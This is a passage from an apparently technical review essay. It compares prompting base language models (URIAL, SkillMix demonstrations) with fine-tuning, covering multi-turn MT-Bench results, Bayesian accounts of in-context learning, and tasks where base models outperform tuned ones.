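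They also showed that a judge model can miss this difference. They fine-tuned one copy of Llama-3-8B on LIMA's 1,000 assistant-style examples and another on 1,000 mathematics problems, then tested both on new problems. The LIMA version got 14.7% right and the mathematics version 46.5%. Yet GPT-4o, using the LIMA study's prompt to compare their answers, preferred the LIMA version 84.4% of the time and the mathematics version 0.24% of the time. But on multi-step questions, the judge favoured the more accurate model.

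The prompted and fine-tuned versions of Mistral scored about the same on the first turn, but MT-Bench's judge might give two models the same rating even if one is more often correct. Zhao and colleagues did not run the matched comparison on a test with fixed answers.

Raghavendra and colleagues regard their results as evidence that the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis is "at best, an over-simplification". *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* offers a way to reconcile those results with the hypothesis. It defines a task's complexity for a given model as roughly the length of the shortest program that gets the model to a certain score. A pretrained model may need a long program to reach a high score, and further training makes a much shorter one sufficient. A need for thousands of examples would then show that an ability is hard to bring out, but the model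 could still have learned it in pretraining.

### Follow-up questions

Each SkillMix example is a single question with a single answer. As Zhao and colleagues added more of these examples to the prompt, scores on MT-Bench's second turns fell, eventually below those of the unprompted base models. Fine-tuning on the same examples raised second-turn scores, and Mistral's score almost reached the 7.21 of its official instruction-tuned version.

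URIAL's three demonstrations, which are also single-turn, had a smaller effect. Mistral scored 5.55 on second turns with URIAL and 5.68 with no prompt, while Llama scored 5.31 with URIAL and 5.17 with no prompt. Both differences are close to the noise level. But in tests of every subset of the three demonstrations on Mistral, more demonstrations tended to raise the first-turn score and lower the second-turn score.

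Zhao and colleagues think that the prompted model copies the style of single exchanges and doesn't adapt to a longer conversation. The prompt's layout suggests, more specifically, that the model treats MT-Bench's request to rewrite the Hawaii travel blog post as one more unrelated question. The prompt lists questions and answers under identical headings, and no question refers to an earlier answer, so 50 demonstrations give the model 50 examples of unrelated questions.

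In fine-tuning, the model sees each SkillMix pair as a separate text, so the data contains neither follow-up questions nor series of unrelated questions. The model can therefore learn to answer like an assistant while keeping the base model's tendency to relate new text to earlier text. Researchers could test this explanation by counting how often prompted models ignore their own first answer.

### Demonstrations with two turns

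If single-turn demonstrations cause the problem, two-turn demonstrations should reduce it. Zhao and colleagues extended URIAL's three examples to two turns. In other prompts, they kept the original URIAL prompt and added three or six random SkillMix examples, each with a follow-up question and answer written by GPT-4o. Some of these prompts also had a label before each group giving the number of single-turn or multi-turn examples.

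| Prompt | Mistral, first turn | Mistral, second turn | Llama, first turn | Llama, second turn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.52 | 5.68 | 6.25 | 5.17 |
| Original URIAL | 6.99 | 5.55 | 6.95 | 5.31 |
| Two-turn URIAL | 7.18 | 5.68 | 7.31 | 6.44 |
| URIAL and 3 two-turn examples, no label | 7.46 | 5.88 | 7.21 | 6.43 |
| URIAL and 3 two-turn examples, label | 7.20 | 6.31 | 7.22 | 6.71 |
| URIAL and 6 two-turn examples, no label | 7.18 | 5.89 | 7.14 | 6.26 |
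| URIAL and 6 two-turn examples, label | 7.24 | 5.78 | 6.89 | 6.33 |
| Official tuned version | 8.06 | 7.21 | 8.27 | 7.73 |

On Llama, every prompt with two-turn examples beat the original URIAL on second turns by about one point or more. The best one scored 6.71, which gives a share of the second-turn gap closed of

(6.71 − 5.17) ÷ (7.73 − 5.17) = 60%

URIAL alone closed only 5% of the gap. On Mistral, the best prompt scored 6.31 and closed 41% of the gap, while URIAL alone left the model slightly further from its tuned version than no prompt did.

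With three two-turn examples in the prompt, the label raised the second-turn score by 0.43 points on Mistral and 0.28 on Llama. It may help by showing where one conversation ends and the next begins, which is hard to tell when a prompt mixes conversations of different lengths. But with six two-turn examples, the label lowered Mistral's score by 0.11 and raised Llama's by 0.07, so its benefit isn't well established.

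Six two-turn examples did no better than three, and on Llama they did worse on both turns, with or without the label. This resembles the plateau on first turns, but the experiment tested only these two numbers of examples, and the paper doesn't report the spread of the scores.

Both shares come from the best of several prompts, so they are probably too high. This matters most for Mistral, because its other four prompts with two-turn examples scored between 5.68 and 5.89 and closed only 0% to 14% of the gap. Llama's improvement is more reliable, because even its weakest prompt with two-turn examples closed 43%.

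With the best prompt, the base models trail their tuned versions by about a point on both first and follow-up questions. With URIAL alone, Llama was 1.32 points behind on first turns and 2.42 behind on second turns. With three two-turn examples and the label, it was 1.05 and 1.02 points behind. Mistral's gaps fell from 1.07 and 1.66 to 0.86 and 0.90. The two-turn examples therefore removed most of the extra gap on the second turn, at least in these runs.

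### A limit of prompting or of the examples

The results suggest that Llama's collapse on follow-up questions came mainly from the examples. In-context learning can handle a second turn if the examples in the prompt include one. For Mistral, the same conclusion depends on a single good result.

Fine-tuning on single-turn data has a similar weakness. Zhou and colleagues held ten live conversations with LIMA, the model they had fine-tuned on 1,000 single exchanges. In six of them, it failed to follow the user's request within three exchanges. They then fine-tuned the base model again, adding 30 multi-turn conversations to the original data. The share of excellent replies rose from 45.2% to 76.1%, and failures dropped from 15 in 42 replies to 1 in 46. The test was small, but the improvement is large enough to take seriously.

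Fine-tuning and prompting therefore both work better with examples of the kind of conversation the model will have. In Zhao and colleagues' tests, fine-tuning on single exchanges still improved follow-up answers, while long prompts of single exchanges made them worse. Even with two-turn examples in its prompt, Mistral scored well below the model fine-tuned only on single exchanges, although fine-tuning used up to 4,000 examples and the prompt contained six in total.

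*How Far Can In-Context Alignment Go?* (2024) provides a counterexample. It compares prompting with two kinds of fine-tuning on the base versions of Llama 2. One used LIMA's 1,000 examples, and the other used Alpaca, a set of about 56,000 answers by GPT-4. These are the second-turn scores on MT-Bench:

| Method | 7B | 13B | 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model, no prompt | 1.74 | 2.05 | 2.88 |
| URIAL | 2.31 | 2.78 | 4.34 |
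| Fine-tuned on LIMA | 2.61 | 2.78 | 3.50 |
| Fine-tuned on Alpaca | 2.59 | 2.68 | 3.03 |
| Official tuned version | 4.88 | 5.05 | 5.98 |

Single-turn demonstrations raised the second-turn score at every model size. On the 70-billion-parameter model, they also beat both kinds of fine-tuning. A variant that marked the boundaries between messages more clearly and used GPT-4's answers in the three demonstrations raised the score further, to 4.91. This closed 65% of the second-turn gap with no two-turn example in the prompt.

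The low unprompted scores explain part of the conflict with the results of Zhao and colleagues, whose base models scored above 5 on second turns with no examples. The unprompted Llama models received only the question, with no heading or instruction, and it's easy to improve on the score of a model that rambles. This doesn't explain why prompting beat fine-tuning at 70B. The fine-tuning may have been weak, since it used QLoRA, which trains only a small number of added weights and keeps the original ones fixed. The prompts and the training data also contained different examples. Perhaps a large model is better at telling a follow-up from an unrelated question, even when all the demonstrations are single-turn. A matched comparison on a larger base model would test this.

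### Learning facts from a prompt and from training

In other kinds of task, prompting generalises better than fine-tuning. In *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025) gave Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash sets of made-up facts, either as a prompt or as fine-tuning data. They then asked questions whose answers followed from the facts but were not stated directly.

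One test used descriptions of fictional celebrities. For the celebrities tested, the training data gave the name before the description, and the test gave the description and asked for the name. With the training data in the prompt, the model was right almost every time. After fine-tuning on the same data, its accuracy was close to zero, because it always chose wrong names that had followed a description during training.

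Other tests replaced ordinary words with invented ones so that the model could not rely on what it already knew:

| Test | Example | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Reversed comparisons | Told that femp are more dangerous than glon, the model compares glon with femp | Prompting somewhat better |
| Syllogisms | Told that all glon are yomp and all troff are glon, the model relates troff to yomp | Prompting much better |
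| New categories | Told only which larger group a category belongs to, the model infers its properties | Little difference |

Fine-tuning worked better when the researchers first had a language model rephrase the facts and write out conclusions from them, then added this text to the training data. In many cases, fine-tuning then did better than prompting.

These results don't contradict Zhao and colleagues', because the two experiments test different abilities. In Lampinen and colleagues' tests, the model needs a particular fact from the examples, and it can read that fact in any direction when the examples are in the prompt. In the SkillMix experiment, the facts in a course plan for older people don't help with a travel blog, so the model has to pick up a way of answering and use it in a new situation. A long prompt of single exchanges also wrongly suggests that each question in that situation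 is unrelated to the last.

Another difference is that Lampinen and colleagues tested only one model, and it was instruction-tuned. Their study therefore doesn't show how well a base model would use the same facts in a prompt.

Raghavendra and colleagues have some evidence on this. They collected 100 news events from after Llama-3-8B's training data ended and asked questions that required combining an event with another fact. One event was that a Miley Cyrus song had topped Spotify's streaming chart for 2023, and the question asked for the name of the chart-topping singer's father. They taught the model each event by fine-tuning, or put the relevant event in the prompt. They did this with the base model and with a version they had already trained to answer multi-step questions:

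| Model | Event learned by fine-tuning | Event in the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 37% | 34% |
| Trained on multi-step questions | 55% | 71% |

The base model showed no clear difference between the two methods on a test of only 100 questions. The trained model did much better with the event in the prompt. Its earlier training contained no news from after the cutoff, so that training must have improved the model's use of the new information. If this holds for other tasks, part of prompting's advantage in Lampinen and colleagues' experiments came from tuning that Gemini had already received, and prompting would have a smaller advantage in a base model given the same facts.

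## What the remaining gap consists of and why it stays

Zhao and colleagues also break down the MT-Bench scores of their nine model pairs by category. With URIAL, the Llama-3.1-8B base model scores close to its tuned version on the humanities and science, but far below it on mathematics and extraction (finding facts in a supplied text).

### Scores by category

Each score below is an average over both turns, and a gap is the tuned score minus the score with URIAL:

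| Category | Llama-3.1-8B, URIAL | Llama-3.1-8B, tuned | Gap, Llama-3.1-8B | Gap, Mistral-7B-v0.2 | Average gap, nine pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 3.25 | 6.50 | 3.25 | 0.05 | 1.46 |
| Extraction | 5.95 | 8.78 | 2.83 | 1.05 | 1.56 |
| Coding | 4.35 | 6.40 | 2.05 | 1.65 | 1.61 |
| Roleplay | 6.95 | 9.00 | 2.05 | 1.95 | 1.20 |
| Reasoning | 3.95 | 5.70 | 1.75 | 2.00 | 1.53 |
| Writing | 7.60 | 9.20 | 1.60 | 1.42 | 1.77 |
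| Humanities | 9.00 | 9.80 | 0.80 | 0.95 | 1.18 |
| Science | 8.00 | 8.60 | 0.60 | 1.87 | 1.20 |

Mathematics, extraction, coding and reasoning, where an answer is usually right or wrong, account for 66% of Llama's total gap. This suggests that the prompt helps the base model respond in a good style but doesn't give it the tuned model's skill.

Mistral fits this interpretation badly. Its tuned version scored 3.40 in mathematics, barely higher than the base model with URIAL (3.35), and the same four categories make up 43% of its gap. Across all nine pairs, the largest average gap is in writing.

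GPT-4-Base shows the opposite pattern. It trails the tuned GPT-4 by 4.02 points in the humanities and 3.55 in writing, but by only 0.82 in mathematics. Its poor follow-up answers probably explain much of this, because a failed follow-up loses more points in a category where good answers score 9 or 10 than in one where they score 6.

The small gaps in the humanities may also be partly due to the rating scale, which stops at 10. All nine tuned models scored between 9.45 and 10.00 in this category, so a base model that scores 9 trails by at most 1 point, even if the tuned answers are far better. Each category also has only 20 answers per model, so changing one rating from 1 to 9 would raise the category score by 0.4.

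Only base models ran with a repetition penalty, which could have widened the gaps in extraction, coding and mathematics. The base Mixtral-8x22B, which apparently ran without the penalty, slightly outscored its tuned version on extraction (9.20 against 9.10). But Llama-2-70B and Mistral-7B-v0.1 also beat their tuned versions on extraction, apparently with the penalty on, so the penalty can't be the full explanation.

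### Knowledge, tools and explicit instructions

*How Far Can In-Context Alignment Go?* compares prompting with tuning on four kinds of task, using the base versions of Llama 2. These are the results for the 70-billion-parameter model:

| Task | Base model, no prompt | URIAL | Fine-tuned on LIMA | Fine-tuned on Alpaca | Official tuned version |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factual questions (Natural Questions) | 42.2% | 34.3% | 34.0% | 32.0% | 29.4% |
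| Tool use (T-Eval, out of 100) | not reported | 46.9 | 17.6 | 42.6 | 41.3 |
| Dialogue (MT-Bench, both turns) | 3.46 | 5.34 | 4.68 | 4.83 | 6.31 |
| Explicit instructions (IF-Eval) | 30.9% | 31.1% | 31.0% | 43.5% | 45.5% |

URIAL beat the tuned version on factual questions and tool use, and lost on dialogue and explicit instructions.

The result on factual questions is weaker than it looks, because the plain base model scored highest. The researchers suggest that both tuning and prompting can reduce a model's existing knowledge, but their scoring method is a simpler explanation. An answer counted as correct only if the right name or date appeared in the first sentence, so a model that knew the fact could lose the point by opening with a greeting or restating the question. When they gave the tuned model its developer's standing instructions, its score fell from 29.4% to 18.0%. The weights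 were the same in both runs, so lost knowledge can't explain the drop.

T-Eval separately tests each step of using a tool, such as planning, choosing the right tool and checking the result. With URIAL, the 13-billion-parameter base model also beat its tuned version, by 45.5 to 39.8, but the 7-billion-parameter model lost to its own, by 28.0 to 31.1. With a different layout and GPT-4's answers in the three demonstrations, the largest base model reached 57.9. However, the researchers used only 100 samples, and some scores depended heavily on layout. On the step that tests following instructions, the 13-billion-parameter model scored 75.5 with URIAL's headings and 22.0 with another way of marking where messages begin and end.

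IF-Eval consists of 541 prompts with requirements that a program can check, such as a length limit. URIAL lowered the scores of the two smaller models on this test, from 26.5% to 20.6% for the 7-billion-parameter model and from 30.0% to 25.0% for the 13-billion-parameter one. All three demonstrations have the same conversational style, and a model that copies it may ignore a request for something different.

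Fine-tuning on a small set of good examples also falls short on IF-Eval. Base models fine-tuned on LIMA's 1,000 examples scored almost the same as those prompted with URIAL at every size, while fine-tuning on Alpaca's 56,000 examples brought the largest model within two points of the official instruction-tuned version.

### Four explanations of the plateau

If more examples could close these gaps, scores should have kept rising beyond 10 to 30 demonstrations. There are at least four possible reasons why they didn't, and each leads to a different prediction:

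| Explanation | Prediction |
|---|---|
| Examples only select a behaviour that the model already has | Scores rise quickly, then stop at a level set by pretraining |
| Small models make poor use of long prompts | Larger base models keep improving as the prompt grows |
| Tuning adds skills, in mathematics and coding for example | Assistant-style examples leave a gap in those skills, and further training narrows it |
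| The benchmark is too small and noisy | A larger benchmark shows gains that MT-Bench misses |

More than one of these can be true at once.

### Examples as evidence about the kind of text

A base model has read recipes, court records, forum quarrels and helpful replies, and it has to infer from the prompt which kind of text it is continuing. Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021), in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*, describe this with probabilities. They assume that a hidden "concept" generates each document in the pretraining data. In short biographies, for instance, a nationality tends to follow a name. A model that reads "Albert Einstein was German", "Mahatma Gandhi was Indian" and "Marie Curie was" can infer this pattern and continue with "Polish". For a list of separate concepts,

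p(output | prompt) = sum over concepts of p(output | concept, prompt) × p(concept | prompt)

Demonstrations change the last term. Each one raises the probability of the concept that fits it and lowers the probability of the others, until one concept has nearly all the probability.

Suppose the odds that a new text is an assistant's conversation are 1 to 1,000, and that each demonstration is ten times as probable in such a conversation as in any other text. The odds after n demonstrations are then (1 ÷ 1,000) × 10ⁿ. Suppose also that the model's assistant-style answers earn 7 points on average and its other continuations earn 3:

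| Demonstrations | Odds of assistant text | Probability | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 to 1,000 | 0.1% | 3.00 |
| 1 | 1 to 100 | 1.0% | 3.04 |
| 2 | 1 to 10 | 9.1% | 3.36 |
| 3 | 1 to 1 | 50.0% | 5.00 |
| 4 | 10 to 1 | 90.9% | 6.64 |
| 5 | 100 to 1 | 99.0% | 6.96 |
| 6 | 1,000 to 1 | 99.9% | 7.00 |

After six demonstrations, adding a hundred more would barely improve the base model's answers. If the tuned model's answers score 8 points, the base model's would stay at about 7, because demonstrations change which kind of answer it gives but not how good its assistant-style answers are.

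Arora, Jurafsky and colleagues (2024), in *Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning*, turn this idea into a formula for the probability that a model gives to the next example after reading n examples of a task:

probability = (ρ₊ × P₊^(Kn+1) + ρ₋ × P₋^(Kn+1)) ÷ (ρ₊ × P₊^(Kn) + ρ₋ × P₋^(Kn))

Here ρ₊ and ρ₋ are the prior probabilities of the right task and of the alternatives. P₊ and P₋ are the probabilities of an example under each, and K measures how much the model learns from one example. As n grows, the result approaches P₊ and the priors stop mattering.

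The formula separates two things that tuning might do. It can raise ρ₊, so that the model acts as an assistant without being shown how. A few demonstrations can make up for a base model's lower ρ₊. Tuning can also raise P₊, the model's competence at the task, which demonstrations don't change in this account. Arora and colleagues tested this distinction on small networks they had trained on artificial data. Small amounts of fine-tuning strongly changed the priors but not the networks' knowledge of each task.

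The formula also predicted the rest of each curve better than a power law did when the researchers fitted both to the first 5%, with an average error of 0.049 compared with 0.062. Over whole curves, the rival formulas fitted about equally well, so a good fit alone doesn't show that a model reasons in this way.

Several results on assistant behaviour match the selection account. *How Far Can In-Context Alignment Go?* builds up the prompt for the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 piece by piece and has GPT-4o rate the answers from 1 to 5. The average was 2.12 with only the question, 2.98 after adding two headings around it, 3.81 after adding URIAL's rules, and 4.83 after adding the three demonstrations. The headings contain no advice on how to answer, so the first increase must come from something the model could already do. Even the lowest-scoring seven-billion-parameter model with demonstrations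 (4.19) scored higher than the best 70-billion-parameter model without them.

The harm from mismatched answers is also consistent with this explanation, since prompts containing them are evidence for a different kind of text. So is the concentration of the effect in an answer's first words. Zhao and colleagues similarly conjecture that demonstrations let a model infer the style of response, but give too weak a learning signal for large numbers of them to help.

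The invented numbers above understate the effect of the first demonstration. On AlpacaEval 2.0, it brought about three quarters of the gain Mistral made from zero to ten demonstrations. Real answers are long, and every token is evidence of whether the text comes from an assistant. If each token of a 300-token answer were only 2% more likely in assistant text than elsewhere, the whole answer would multiply the odds of assistant text by 1.02³⁰⁰, or about 380. One or two demonstrations would then be enough to identify the text as an assistant's. The further gain between three and ten would need another cause, perhaps that the model was narrowing its predictions from assistants in general to the style of SkillMix.

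The same reasoning allows for tasks such as Banking77, where each example rules out only a few of the possible ways to assign messages to labels.

Xie and colleagues' proof depends on assumptions that may not hold for a chatbot. It assumes that the model encountered the concept behind the examples during pretraining. It also assumes that each example adds more evidence for that concept than the transitions between examples take away. These transitions are unnatural because few real documents jump from one unrelated question to the next. Their experiments used a small artificial dataset. *The Mystery of In-Context Learning* (2023), a survey, credits them with the first Bayesian interpretation and lists later work that relaxes their assumptions.

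Examples in a prompt may also do more than select among abilities the model already has. *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?* (2024) cites a study by Raventós and colleagues in which a model's ability to learn entirely new tasks from a prompt depended on how varied its training tasks were. A base model with very varied training might therefore learn something from demonstrations that its training data did not contain in that form.

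### Model size and long prompts

A version of Llama-2-7B kept improving on Banking77 up to about 750 demonstrations, so the plateau at 10 to 30 doesn't come from a general inability of small models to use long prompts. But combining the useful parts of fifty long answers could be harder than finding a similar message and copying its label.

Larger base models seem to benefit more from short prompts. *How Far Can In-Context Alignment Go?* reports that URIAL closed 43% of the first-turn gap at 7 billion parameters, 47% at 13 billion and 88% at 70 billion. The tuned versions scored about the same at every size (6.54, 6.71 and 6.65), so the larger base models came closer because their own scores were higher.

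In Zhao and colleagues' results, the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 trailed its tuned version by less than the 8-billion one did on first turns (1.25 points against 1.45), but by more on second turns (3.42 against 2.77). Mixtral-8x22B, with about 176 billion parameters, did well on both turns, while GPT-4-Base had the largest second-turn gap.

None of this tests the prediction directly, because each prompt had only three examples. Testing a large base model with 3, 30 and 250 examples would. If its scores still leveled off at 30, model size would be a poor explanation of the plateau.

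### Skills that tuning may add

Developers tune their models on mathematics, code and people's preferences as well as on friendly answers. If this training adds skill, three hundred examples of good manners shouldn't make up for it. The best evidence comes from comparing two generations of Meta's 70-billion-parameter models:

| Category | Llama-2-70B, URIAL | Llama-3-70B, URIAL | Llama-2-70B, tuned | Llama-3-70B, tuned |
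|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 3.60 | 3.80 | 4.10 | 7.35 |
| Coding | 4.15 | 4.35 | 3.75 | 7.85 |
| Extraction | 7.70 | 6.20 | 7.40 | 9.75 |
| Humanities | 9.75 | 8.00 | 9.85 | 10.00 |

The tuned model gained more than three points in mathematics and four in coding, while the prompted base model gained 0.20 in each.

Some of the tuned model's new skill may have come from pretraining rather than tuning, even though URIAL did not bring it out in the base model. It would be surprising if Meta's newer base model had learned almost no extra mathematics or coding in pretraining. Its scores with URIAL also fell in extraction and the humanities, which suggests that the prompt worked less well on this model.

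Fine-tuning results are consistent with the tuned models' scores. Raghavendra and colleagues found that accuracy in mathematics kept rising as the number of training problems grew into the thousands, long after formatting errors had stopped falling. On IF-Eval, the large Alpaca dataset helped much more than LIMA.

Skill explains less of the gap for Mistral-7B-v0.2. Its tuned version is no better at mathematics but is well ahead in roleplay and science. Fine-tuning the base model on SkillMix's 4,000 answers, with no preference training, brought it close to the official tuned version. Training on ordinary question-answer pairs therefore seems able to close much of this model's gap, although putting the same pairs in a prompt did not.

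### Noise and small benchmarks

MT-Bench could easily miss a gain of 0.1 points, so the plateau may hide a slow rise.

Noise can't explain the gap itself, though. Even with the best prompt from the greedy search, Llama-3.1-8B scored 7.81 on first turns, 0.46 below its tuned version. The benchmark can also detect improvement, since fine-tuning on more SkillMix examples kept raising scores on the same 80 questions.

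Scores also plateau on AlpacaEval 2.0, which has ten times as many questions as MT-Bench, and the searched prompts look less effective there. Adding the SkillMix examples found by the search raised Llama's win rate only from 7.28% to between 8.16% and 8.61%. For Mistral, two of the three searched prompts scored below URIAL's 8.22%, and the third reached 8.55%. If MT-Bench were too small to detect real gains, we would expect the larger benchmark to show more of them.

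However, both benchmarks use a judge model, which could miss gains in correctness no matter how many questions it grades. A scaling run on tests with fixed answers would address this better than adding questions for the same judge.

### Reasoning from a prompt back to pretraining

If a base model succeeds with a prompt, the ability was available before tuning, but if it fails, the prompt may just have been poor.

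Mistral-7B-v0.2's score depends heavily on the prompt. With six demonstrations in the revised paper, it scored 7.43 on first turns when the demonstrations had correct answers and 1.50 when each question was paired with an answer from a different category. The 1.50 doesn't measure what the model learned in pretraining, and the 7.43 isn't a final measure either, because the model scored 7.52 with only four demonstrations. Prompting experiments can set a minimum for what the base model can do but not a maximum, because a later prompt may score higher.

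A base model's success also needs careful interpretation, because part of it can come from the influence of tuned models on the prompt. GPT-4 Turbo, a tuned model, wrote the SkillMix demonstrations that the paper prints. A base model given fifty of them sees how a tuned model organizes an answer and how much detail it gives, so the control is not fully independent of tuning. The influence is less direct in URIAL, because Lin and colleagues wrote its answers by hand but modelled their style on ChatGPT's.

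Using a tuned model's output as the example affects some conclusions more than others. The example, a plan for a computer course, contains nothing about Hawaii, so the facts and fluent prose in the decent travel blog post came from the base model. The base model may have copied the seven numbered headings, though. The experiment shows that it can copy this layout and apply it to a new subject, but not that it would have used the layout without a tuned model's example, or that pretraining made the layout more likely.

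Demonstrations that people wrote without chatbot answers as a guide would make a cleaner control. Askell and colleagues' 2021 prompt comes close, since it predates ChatGPT. Comparing such a prompt with SkillMix on the same base model would show how much of the score depends on imitating a tuned model's answers.

### Are tuned answers within a base model's range?

Lake, Choi and Durrett (2025) argue in *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism* that a prompted base model can produce much the same answers as its tuned version, not just score well. They also argue that current tuning captures the useful part of the base model's behaviour without extending it. Their guiding principle is that if a prompt can consistently bring out an ability, it is reasonable to say that the model has it.

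When asked what medicine to take for a cold, the base Llama-2-7B gave a different answer each time. One answer recommended common painkillers, another recommended a hot bath and rest, and a third was a fragment of computer data. The tuned version gave one long answer that covered most of the useful suggestions. On open-ended questions generally, content that appeared only in the base model's answers tended to be unhelpful. Tuning seemed to combine the useful content from several of the base model's answers and drop the rest.

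The researchers then tried to make base versions of Llama 2 and Mistral imitate their tuned versions. They measured similarity by dividing the number of word stems that two answers share by the number that appear in either. Two answers with 100 distinct stems each, 50 in common, would score 50 ÷ 150, or 0.33. Tuned answers to the same question also differ from one another, so the researchers tested whether the base model's answers could get as close to a tuned answer as another tuned answer would.

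With the most helpful prompt, Llama-2-7B came near this standard:

| Questions | Base model's similarity to tuned answers | Tuned answers' similarity to each other |
|---|---|---|
| 50 open-ended questions from LIMA | 0.33 | 0.34 |
| 434 questions on disputed topics | 0.31 | 0.36 |

Before each answer, that prompt included GPT-4's summary of what the tuned model had said to the same question. The result shows that a base model can expand an outline in its tuned version's style, but not that it would have chosen the same points on its own. With plain URIAL on the LIMA questions, GPT-4 rated the depth of the base model's answers at 3.46 out of 5 and the tuned version's at 4.72.

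The comparison also favours the base model, because its figures come from the closest of five attempts, while the tuned model's are averages over pairs of answers. Word overlap is also only a rough measure of shared meaning, since "safe" and "not safe" overlap almost completely. As a partial check, the researchers had GPT-4 rate 30 pairs of answers from each set, with 2 points for matching content and format. The averages were 1.73 for the LIMA questions and 1.40 for the disputed topics.

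Saying that an answer is "within range" of a base model is informative only if we also specify how likely the answer must be or how much help the prompt may give. Otherwise every answer is within range, because a language model gives every possible text some probability, whether it is a correct proof or nonsense. A summary of the desired answer is a lot of help, and a similar hint for a mathematics problem could give away the solution.

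Lake and colleagues tested models of about seven billion parameters and left out coding, rewriting and summarising, because those tasks have narrow solutions or different standards of quality. Their evidence is good for the questions they chose, and it supports the view that a base model already has most of the material for an open-ended answer. It isn't relevant to Llama-3.1-8B's large gaps in mathematics, coding and extraction.

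### Tasks where base models do better

On some tasks, the tuned model does worse than the base model. West and Potts (2025), in *Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity*, asked Llama-3.1 models for a random whole number from 0 to 10. The base models' answers were much closer to an even spread, while the tuned versions strongly favoured 7. At rock-paper-scissors against an opponent that could see its probabilities, the 70-billion-parameter base model lost 15 more rounds per 100 than it won, compared with 50 more for Meta's tuned version. Human judges found the base models' poems more original, but tuned models seemed to write more pleasant ones.

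Base models can also predict what people do better than tuned models can. Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart (2026), in *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive*, compared 120 pairs of base and tuned models on about 10,000 human decisions in games with several rounds, such as bargaining. The base model predicted better in 213 comparisons and the tuned model in 22. The tuned models predicted better on single-round games and choices between lotteries, where people behave more as textbooks predict.

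In *Post-training makes large language models less human-like*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2026) used a much larger collection of psychology experiments and found that tuning consistently made models worse at predicting people's responses. The loss grew with newer generations of Qwen models, from a very small 0.02 standard deviations in Qwen2 to a still modest 0.16 in Qwen3.5. But fine-tuning a model on human responses made it better at predicting responses in new experiments, so the loss depends on what developers train a model to do.
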